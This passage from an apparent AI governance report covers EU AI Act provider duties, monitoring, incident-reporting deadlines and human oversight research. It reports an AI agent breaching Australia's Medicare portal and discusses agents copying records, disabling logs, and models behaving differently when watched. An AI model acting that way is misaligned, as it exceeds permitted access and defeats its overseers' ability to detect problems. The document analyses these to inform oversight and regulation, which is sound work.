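These benefits matter most when a model's worst likely misuse is modest. If a model could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a single malicious user could cause serious harm, and the developer could not revoke that user's copy. The AI Act roughly follows this reasoning by withholding the relief from models that pose systemic risk. However, it presumes systemic risk based on training compute, which the Commission calls an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities.

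### When a customer changes the model or its purpose

Responsibility can move to a customer in two ways under the AI Act, one for systems and one for models.

Article 25 covers high-risk systems. A deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
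- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the hospital buys a general office chatbot and tells nurses to use it to rank emergency patients. Emergency triage is on the Act's high-risk list, so the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must document, test and monitor it. The chatbot's seller stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out converting its product to high-risk use. Article 25 is in one of the sections that the Digital Omnibus delayed, so it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

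Under the Commission's guidelines, whoever modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The indicative threshold is met when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A software firm that adapts the model to medical language with 10²¹ FLOP uses one twenty-thousandth of that. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still more than three thousand times what the firm used.

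The Commission accepts that few modifications meet this test today. A user can remove a model's safeguards with very little further training, so someone who makes a model dangerous this way will usually stay far below the compute threshold. The original developer then remains the only provider of a general-purpose model in the chain, although it did not make the change and can't undo it. The Commission could still hold the modifier responsible, because the criterion is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is only an indicator of that. It has not said whether removing safeguards counts as such a change.

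A developer can also pass on responsibility for its model by clearly ruling out distribution and use in the EU. If a firm nevertheless builds the model into a product for sale there, the guidelines treat that firm as the model's provider. The firm must then document a model it did not train, and may have no way to get the information it needs.

The hospital could face a similar problem if it built its triage system on an open model without systemic risk. It would have full control over its own copy and would be the system's provider. But the model's developer would not have to give it the documentation that the provider of a closed model must supply, so the hospital would have to rely on what the developer had published and on its own tests.

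## Monitoring and incident reporting

A hospital can pause or repair its triage tool only after somebody notices a problem. Most frameworks therefore call for monitoring, but they use the word for three activities that need different data and often different people.

Performance monitoring covers accuracy, bias and drift, a decline in performance as the data a system receives change. For the triage tool, the hospital would compare scores with final diagnoses each month, by sex and age group. Usage monitoring covers who uses a system and what they do with it. It would reveal a manager using a tool meant for emergencies to rank patients for bed closures, or a customer asking a chatbot for help with malware. Conduct monitoring covers what the system itself does and matters most for agents. If the triage tool could act on the hospital's network, someone would have to check whether it opened records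 outside its task or switched off a log.

A system can perform well on one measure and badly on another. For example, an agent might rank every patient correctly but copy their records to an unauthorized server, and a monthly accuracy report would not reveal the copying.

### What each text requires

Three articles of the AI Act govern the monitoring of high-risk systems. Article 12, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires these systems to be technically able to log events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer.

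The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital, as deployer, to monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. This threshold is unusually low, since the hospital doesn't need to wait for harm or proof.

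The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider, here the software firm, to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to evaluate whether the tool still complies with the Act. The firm must base this monitoring on a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. It can see the tool's scores, but only the hospital knows which patients turned out to have had a heart attack. Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant" but doesn't list the data they must send, so a careful firm would specify the data in the sales contract. A provider of police systems may learn even less, because the duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement deployers.

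All three articles mainly concern performance and address conduct indirectly. The provider must check its system against requirements that include robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight and, where relevant, analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. If an agent evaded its operator, that would be evidence of non-compliance. But no provision requires the provider to look for such behaviour, and a monitoring plan that tracked only error rates might satisfy an inspector. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, due by September 2027, could close this gap.

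No hospital has to keep these logs yet, because Articles 12 and 26 are both among the provisions that the Digital Omnibus delayed.

The 2026 amendment added a rule that comes closer to a duty to monitor use. It bans systems meant to generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), abuse detection is one of the possible safeguards, and providers are expected to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. For a provider that runs its system through a website, this could include tracking misuse. However, a recital only helps to interpret the law, and this one concerns a narrow class of harm.

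The Code of Practice covers all three kinds of monitoring, but only where they bear on systemic risk. Signatories agree to gather information after release that could show that a risk is unacceptable. The Code's examples include user feedback, bug bounties, records of broken usage rules and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. They also include model features that outsiders can't see, such as hidden chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Since loss of control is one of the systemic risks the Code names, signatories can't limit their monitoring to what customers do.

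NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) covers post-deployment monitoring and incident response under two functions, MEASURE and MANAGE. Under MEASURE 2.4, organisations monitor the "functionality and behavior" of a system and its components in production, which can cover both performance and conduct. MEASURE 3.1 adds the tracking of unanticipated and emergent risks, partly by comparing intended with actual performance. Under MANAGE 4.1, organisations implement post-deployment monitoring plans that include mechanisms for user input, appeal and override, incident response, recovery, decommissioning and change management. MANAGE 3.2 is particularly relevant to software firms because it extends regular monitoring to the pre-trained models used in their products. NIST states that these actions are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among them.

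ISO/IEC 42001 leaves more to the organisation, which decides under Clause 9.1 what to monitor, how and when. Annex A sets a minimum for systems in operation, including system and performance monitoring, and requires the organisation to keep event logs at least while a system is in use. An auditor could therefore certify a firm that monitors a system's accuracy but not its conduct, provided the firm's risk assessment supports that choice. NIST's crosswalk pairs GOVERN 1.5, which covers monitoring the risk management process, with the ISO clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment, so this pairing is little evidence that anyone monitors a running system.

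For US federal agencies, M-25-21 makes ongoing monitoring one of the minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must test and periodically review each use to detect adverse effects, changes to the system and changes in the context or data. SB 53 has no general monitoring duty, but a large developer's published framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. China's Interim Measures focus on content and use. A provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating it and correct the model, and one that finds a customer using the service unlawfully must act against the customer and keep records.

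| Text | Performance | Use | The system's own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 26(5) and 72 | Required for high-risk systems, once the rules apply | Only where it reveals a risk | Not named; covered indirectly |
| Code of Practice | Where relevant to systemic risk | Where relevant to systemic risk | Where relevant to systemic risk |
| NIST MEASURE and MANAGE | Recommended | Recommended, mainly through user input | Recommended ("behavior") |
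| ISO/IEC 42001 | Minimum under Annex A | The organisation decides | The organisation decides |
| M-25-21 | Required for high-impact uses | Changes in context | Not named |
| China's Interim Measures | Not the focus | Required where the provider finds unlawful use | Only as unlawful output |

### Why monitoring is hard in practice

Monitoring requirements achieve little without reliable ways to monitor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), produced for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, catalogues the difficulties. The centre held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and its researchers reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the material into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

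Monitoring performance requires a correct answer to compare with, which often comes late, is expensive to obtain or never comes. For example, a patient whom the triage tool ranked low may go home and have a heart attack in another city, and the hospital will count the score as correct. Participants also wanted agreed baselines and thresholds for deviation that would trigger a review. Article 72 sets no such threshold, so two firms that observe the same drop in accuracy could lawfully respond in opposite ways.

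Monitoring use conflicts with privacy because detailed logs reveal more about patients as well as about misuse. Tools that summarise conversations in aggregate protect privacy better but can't establish what a user intended. Employers may not know which systems their staff use on personal devices. One participant reported that many organisations do not check for breaches of their terms of service, even by customers who adapt models to produce child sexual abuse material.

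This scheme has no category for the system's own conduct. Rao and colleagues place deceptive behaviour under security, as the only challenge specific to that category. A model may behave well when it detects monitoring and differently when it doesn't, which would make evidence from monitoring unreliable. Actions on the internet are also hard to trace to the agent that took them, because no standard identifier links the two. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

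Monitoring long agent tasks is expensive, particularly with a person in the loop, and companies gain little from reporting incidents when rivals can keep theirs quiet. Participants were unsure where to report problems with a model's behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws. They also complained that incident monitoring follows news coverage.

The report is a good guide to what practitioners worry about. It doesn't measure how often monitoring fails, and the number of quotations in a category partly reflects who came to the workshops. It also predates the agent incidents of 2026, which may be why conduct takes up so little of it.

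### What companies must report, and how fast

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report monitoring findings that qualify as "serious incidents". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition: an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes near misses. If the triage tool ranks a heart-attack patient last and the nurse catches the error, the software firm can record it in its monitoring file but does not have to report it.

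The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within a fixed period after awareness of the incident. Suppose a patient dies in 2028 after the tool ranked her too low, and the hospital realises this on 1 March. The hospital must immediately tell the software firm, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The firm must report as soon as it suspects that the tool caused the death, and by 11 March at the latest. If the patient had survived with serious harm, the limit would be 16 March. Because the period can start when the deployer becomes aware, a hospital that takes a week to write to the firm may use up most of the firm's time. The firm can send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline.

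If the tool is a medical device, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and the death would be reported through the system for medical devices.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A provider that repairs the system without first informing them could therefore break the law by destroying evidence, even if the repair works. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission of every serious incident.

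Judging by the published drafts, companies still lack final guidance on several of these terms. The Act set an August 2025 deadline for it, but the European Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until November.

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55(1)(c), which already applies. They must document and report relevant information "without undue delay", as quoted in actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice replaces that phrase with deadlines in days. The Commission has also issued a template for these providers and clarified that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

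| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Without undue delay | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate |
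| Code of Practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
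| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident with a frontier model | 72 hours after the developer determines that it occurred | New York State, through an office in its Department of Financial Services |
| China's Interim Measures | Unlawful content or unlawful use | No number of hours or days | The competent authority |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, since November 2025 | Larger security incidents on an operator's network | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police |

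The reporting deadlines are hard to rank because they apply to such different events. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but both states define the reportable event narrowly. China's four-hour deadline applies to network security incidents in general and covers AI companies as network operators. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would add federal reporting duties in the United States.

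The voluntary texts set no deadlines but specify different recipients. In MANAGE 4.3, NIST asks organisations to communicate incidents and errors to relevant AI actors, "including affected communities". ISO/IEC 42001 calls for organisations to plan how they will inform a system's users about incidents.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website of Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. None of the rules in the table required OpenAI to tell the government, and only the Code of Practice plausibly required it to tell anyone.

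- **AI Act, Article 73: no.** It covers high-risk systems and incidents in a member state, and it had no practical effect in June.
- **AI Act, Article 55(1)(c): probably not.** The duty applied to OpenAI's most capable models on the EU market, but the breach had no reported consequence of the kind that makes an incident "serious".
- **Code of Practice: possibly.** OpenAI is a signatory, and the Code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI could dispute that this breach was serious. As with the Hugging Face attack a month later, the answer also depends on whether the model behind the agent was on the market or headed for it.
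- **SB 53: probably not.** Nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. That leaves the category for models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, and it requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.
- **RAISE Act: no.** It was not yet in effect.
- **China's rules: no.** The agent attacked an Australian system, and the breach had no evident link to a service or network in mainland China.

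The OpenAI agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the incident in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. He considered the direct effects minor and directed much of his anger at the delay, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious that disclosure took months. The government may have caused some of the delay itself, since *Inside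 OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) cites emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

Even a timely report under the Code would have gone to regulators in Brussels. The Australian government was the victim in this matter, neither a customer of OpenAI nor a regulator entitled to a report, and the reporting rules for AI are written for regulators. NIST's phrase about affected communities comes closest to a duty to warn the victim, but following it is voluntary.

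Privacy and cybersecurity laws protect victims of breaches, but they place the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for instance, gives that organisation 72 hours to notify the authority. This works when the organisation discovers the intrusion itself, but in the Medicare case the company behind the intruder had the information, and the organisation holding the data had to wait for it.

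A duty on developers to notify any outsider whose non-public systems their agents enter would fill this gap. Agents visit thousands of websites, mostly harmlessly, so the duty could produce too many notifications. Limiting it to unauthorised access would exclude nearly all of these visits. A harder problem is that every deadline of this kind runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that doesn't monitor its agents' conduct may never have anything to report. A notification duty would therefore depend on a monitoring duty, and the binding rules on monitoring are weakest on agents' conduct.

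### How often companies find their own failures

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure whether monitoring and reporting leave evidence when AI systems fail. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after deployment, and removed malicious misuse, scams, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480. A program then searched the reports and their metadata for evidence on nine provisions of the AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR.

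Companies' internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5 per cent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the rest. In 77.1 per cent of cases, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Reports indicated that the system was recalled, suspended or removed in 57.5 per cent of cases, usually after harm and under outside pressure. The study rated 87.5 per cent of the incidents that companies detected themselves as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others.

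That last comparison is the paper's main finding, but also its weakest. The program judged compliance with Article 72 partly by how each incident came to light, so incidents that companies detected internally tended to count as compliant for that very reason, and the method itself produces some of the gap. The percentages correspond to 21 of 24 incidents and 24 of 456. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller group of incidents may come from unusually well-run companies, and that firms often fix problems before the public hears of them. They still use these 24 cases to project that compliance could rise from below 10 to above 85 per cent, which is far more than the data can support.

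The study also cites a similar gap under the NIST framework as independent confirmation, but the two measures seem to rest on much the same evidence. The 21 and 24 compliant incidents add up to 45, or 9.4 per cent of the sample, which is exactly the share in which the study found continuous monitoring under NIST.

The 77.1 per cent figure has other problems. It represents 370 of all 480 incidents, although Article 72 covers only high-risk systems. The article's duties had no practical effect on any of these companies when the incidents happened, so the companies can't have breached them. Press reports also rarely describe a firm's internal monitoring, even where it exists. Mumtaz and colleagues separate "non-compliant" from "insufficient evidence", but they apply the distinction differently across frameworks. They mostly counted silence in the reports as non-compliance under Article 72 and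 as insufficient evidence under the GDPR, where 92.2 per cent of the applicable incidents ended up in that class. Differences between the figures for the two laws therefore mainly reflect coding rules.

The same caution applies to the finding that 82.9 per cent of applicable incidents showed no sign of a report under Article 73, because companies send these reports to authorities and newspapers would seldom learn of them.

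Mumtaz and colleagues report that 99.6 per cent of incidents lacked evidence of a data-protection impact assessment, which Article 35 of the GDPR requires for risky processing. The method they describe does not account for this result, because Article 35 is not in their table of nine coded provisions. The remaining 0.4 per cent corresponds to two of 480 incidents, but to no whole number of the 219 incidents to which they considered the GDPR applicable, so the percentage probably includes many incidents that the regulation did not cover.

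Several of the study's labels for the NIST categories don't match NIST's text:

| Category | Label in the study | Subject in NIST's text | Where NIST puts the labelled subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANAGE 1 | Monitoring | Prioritising and responding to risks | MEASURE 2.4, MANAGE 4.1 |
| MANAGE 2 | Response | Strategies to increase benefits and reduce harm | Partly here, in MANAGE 2.3 |
| MANAGE 3 | Communication | Risks from third parties | MANAGE 4.3 |
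| MANAGE 4 | Decommissioning | Plans for risk treatment, recovery and communication | GOVERN 1.7, MANAGE 4.1; deactivation in MANAGE 2.4 |
| GOVERN 4 | Accountability | A culture that considers and communicates risk | GOVERN 2 |

The 57.5 per cent can be read as a rough measure of how many reports mention a system's removal, but not as a rate of alignment with MANAGE 4. It may include reports in which no system was removed, because the program looked for words such as "recall", "suspension" and "shutdown". Those words might appear whether campaigners demanded a suspension or a company ordered one. Mumtaz and colleagues list a comparison with expert judgments as future work, so the error rate is unknown.

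The finding that outsiders detect most publicly known failures is better supported, though a database built from public reports would show that pattern even if companies caught most failures early. The study also does not cover misuse, which the researchers removed from the sample. A better estimate would require the companies' own records, or the reports that authorities receive under Article 73 once the high-risk rules apply. Authorities could publish those reports in anonymised form, with an added field recording who noticed the problem first.

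## Human intervention while a system is running

A nurse who thinks an AI triage tool has ranked a patient too low must act before the delay harms the patient. She needs a working control, enough knowledge of the tool to use that control well, and permission to override it. The EU AI Act divides responsibility for these between the provider, which must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it (Article 14), and the deployer, which must appoint those people (Article 26). Neither article applies before December 2027.

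### The five abilities in Article 14

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 14, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. If the triage tool does badly with patients who don't speak the local language, the nurse has to be able to learn this.
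- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
- (c) interpret the output correctly. The nurse must know whether a score of 7 means a high risk or seventh place in the queue.
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

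Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call this list a loose collection. A stop button is concrete, whereas "properly understand" leaves much room for interpretation. Automation bias is only one of many psychological effects that matter. The list also omits the system's input, although a nurse who can't see that someone mistyped a blood pressure can't judge the resulting score.

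The second ability is the hardest to develop because it depends on the user's own awareness, which a provider can't build into the system. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, suggests in a non-binding guide that providers include a "forced error" mode, which shows users wrong outputs to test whether they notice. The guide also recommends training that ends with an assessment.

Whether it is safe to use the fifth ability, halting the system, depends on what happens afterward. A smart insulin pump, one of AESIA's worked cases, could leave the patient without insulin if it simply stops. Halting the triage tool is safe only if staff can immediately start ranking patients by hand.

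Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. An inspector can check that the nurse can override a score, but nothing in the list obliges her to do so when the score is wrong. The article does refer to results, requiring that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" and that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A court could therefore find that a working override button is not enough if the nurse is overwhelmed. But the article doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

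The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Human review is therefore required before acting, whereas the five abilities only make it possible. However, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

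### The person whom the deployer appoints

Article 26(2) of the European Commission's text requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them as needed. The hospital would need someone who can recognise an urgent case, knows how this tool tends to fail and is allowed to change a score without asking a superior.

The article sets no staffing level and no minimum time for each decision. A hospital that gave one nurse 400 scores an hour to review would struggle to show that she had the "necessary support", but an inspector would have only that general phrase to rely on. The provider could make a breach easier to prove, because Article 14 lets it specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and deployers must follow the instructions for use. If the software firm's instructions capped the load at 40 scores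 per nurse per hour, a hospital that ignored the cap would probably be in breach. But the firm has little reason to set such a cap, because it would make the tool more expensive to run than a competitor's.

People may also have formal authority to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding a system should not harm the careers of staff who work under a throughput target. If a hospital judges its nurses by how many patients they process, every override counts against the nurse who makes it.

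### Interface, person or outcome

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 already applies, unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

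The word "solely" might let an organisation escape the article by having an employee click "approve". *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites guidance meant to prevent this. European data-protection authorities want oversight to be more than a "token gesture", and the UK regulator does not accept rubber-stamping as human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it. By analogy, the triage score could fall under Article 22 if nurses nearly always follow it.

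In the United States, OMB's M-25-21 requires federal agencies to ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to each high-impact use of AI. Agencies must train the people who operate it and, where practicable, have a fail-safe that limits serious harm. They must also offer affected people human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that organisations decide in advance which agent actions, such as irreversible ones, require human approval, and check whether human oversight stays effective over time.

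| Rule | Interface | Person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Required | Must be able to act; two must confirm a remote biometric match | Risk reduction is the aim, with no measured level |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Not covered | Required, with competence, training, authority and support | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not covered | Required for most significant decisions, at the latest when someone asks | None |
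| M-25-21 | Fail-safe, where practicable | Required, with training | Oversight must suit the use, with no measured level |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Approval checkpoints recommended | Recommended | Checks on whether oversight works recommended |

None of these texts sets a numerical standard for reviewers' performance. A deployer could comply with most of them without knowing whether its reviewers improve or worsen decisions.

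### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably do that only under four conditions:

1. **Causal power.** She can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her none, and neither does an override that the next department ignores.
2. **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to see the risk and choose a remedy. She doesn't need to know everything about the system.
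3. **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can work so dull that no normal person could stay attentive.
4. **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter who must fill posts quickly and also check the hiring tool for unfairness has a conflict between the two jobs.

On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. The nurse with nine seconds per score has causal power but very little epistemic access, so she isn't morally responsible for most of the errors she misses, whatever is in her job description. People's own sense of responsibility seems to work similarly. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone-oversight experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable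 and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one.

Most of the conditions have a counterpart in the AI Act. The ability to override or stop a system gives overseers causal power, and the ability to understand the system and interpret its output gives them epistemic access. Article 26 adds competence and authority. Fitting intentions have hardly any counterpart, because the law regulates people's actions rather than their intentions. Employers can still influence intentions through job design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) proposes making the work motivating and its contribution visible.

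Sterz and colleagues keep the conditions deliberately vague and leave open how much of each is enough. The conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight fails than for judging whether it is adequate. A hospital that finds its nurses missing errors can ask whether they lack time, knowledge, alertness or a reason to care, and each answer calls for a different remedy.

### What reviewers catch

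Three recent experiments measured what people do when they review an AI system's work.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew where every error was. Participants caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that they had to apply the task's rules to see. Only 21 per cent of participants accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anybody who didn't know a technical distinction.

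Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also wrongly changed fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it. The drop in rejections when they required extra work matters for compliance, because many organisations ask staff to justify each override in writing. This creates a record but also gives tired reviewers a reason to agree with the machine.

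Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. Participants were equally likely to follow either system's recommendations. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. In this experiment, choosing a better system helped in a way that adding a human reviewer did not. This finding is awkward for the Commission because its own legislation relies on human overseers to protect fundamental rights.

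*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who each supervised a coding agent through six short programming tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code had a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed.

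In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory check, but often the extra check could not have exposed the fault. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced a result that showed the fault but did not recognise what it meant.

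Experience helped participants fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though these groups had only six and seven people. A recent failure may also have helped. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is based on six people, and the researchers treat it as suggestive.

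The exact percentages don't transfer to a hospital. The emissions study used paid online workers, and four of its seven scored tables contained errors, a far higher rate than in any tool someone would buy. In the coding study, the share of defects fixed ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task. The more general finding is that reviewers catch errors visible on the surface and miss those they can find only if they know what to look for. A lawyer who asks whether "a human reviewed the output" will get the same answer whether the reviewer caught the errors or missed them.

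### When a reviewer adds errors

Beck and colleagues call it undercorrection when a reviewer accepts a wrong output and overcorrection when she rejects a correct one. Since a good system produces far more correct outputs than wrong ones, even a low rate of overcorrection can outweigh all the errors she fixes.

Suppose the triage tool makes 10,000 decisions and 200 of them are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 per cent of the wrong decisions, which removes 60 errors and leaves 140. She also wrongly reverses only 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, but this adds 98 errors, so the total rises from 200 to 238.

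In general, if a share *e* of decisions is wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and reverses a share *f* of the right ones, the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review helps only if *ce* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*). The same reviewer therefore has quite different effects on different systems:

| Wrong decisions in 10,000 before review | Corrected | Newly wrong | Wrong after review |
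|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 99 | 169 |
| 200 | 60 | 98 | 238 |
| 500 | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 790 |

Her interventions prevent as many errors as they cause when the tool's error rate is about 3.2 per cent. Below that rate, the hospital would have fewer errors if she left the tool alone. An oversight arrangement that used to help may therefore start to do harm when a software firm improves its tool, even though nobody has changed the arrangement.

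The calculation counts all errors as equal, which they rarely are. If each of the 60 corrections rescues a patient with a heart attack and each of the 98 reversals sends a healthy person to a doctor too early, the hospital should accept the higher number of errors. It could let nurses raise a patient's priority freely but have them get a second opinion before lowering it.

The hospital could also have the nurse review fewer cases. Suppose the tool's 1,000 least certain scores contain 120 of its 200 errors. If she reviews only those scores, and her rates of correcting and adding errors stay the same, she corrects 36 errors and adds about 9, so the total falls to about 173. This works only if the tool's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes. The other 80 errors, in scores with higher certainty, would reach patients without review.

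### Green's objection and the replies

Green surveyed 41 policies on government use of algorithms and found three approaches. Twenty policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

The first problem is that people can't do what the policies ask of them. They defer to wrong advice and override good advice. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores to detain defendants recommended for release, and their overrides are harsher for Black defendants. Explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Green also sees a mismatch when an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then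 asks the same staff to check the predictions.

The second flaw follows from the first. If the law treats ineffective oversight as a safeguard, it makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing because they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because it found that the score had not changed it. Green replies that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it has to be good enough to justify this. Oversight also shifts blame to lower-level staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he admitted that the system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time.

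Green would require a written justification from the agency rather than simply remove the human. The agency would have to explain why an algorithm suits the decision at all and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

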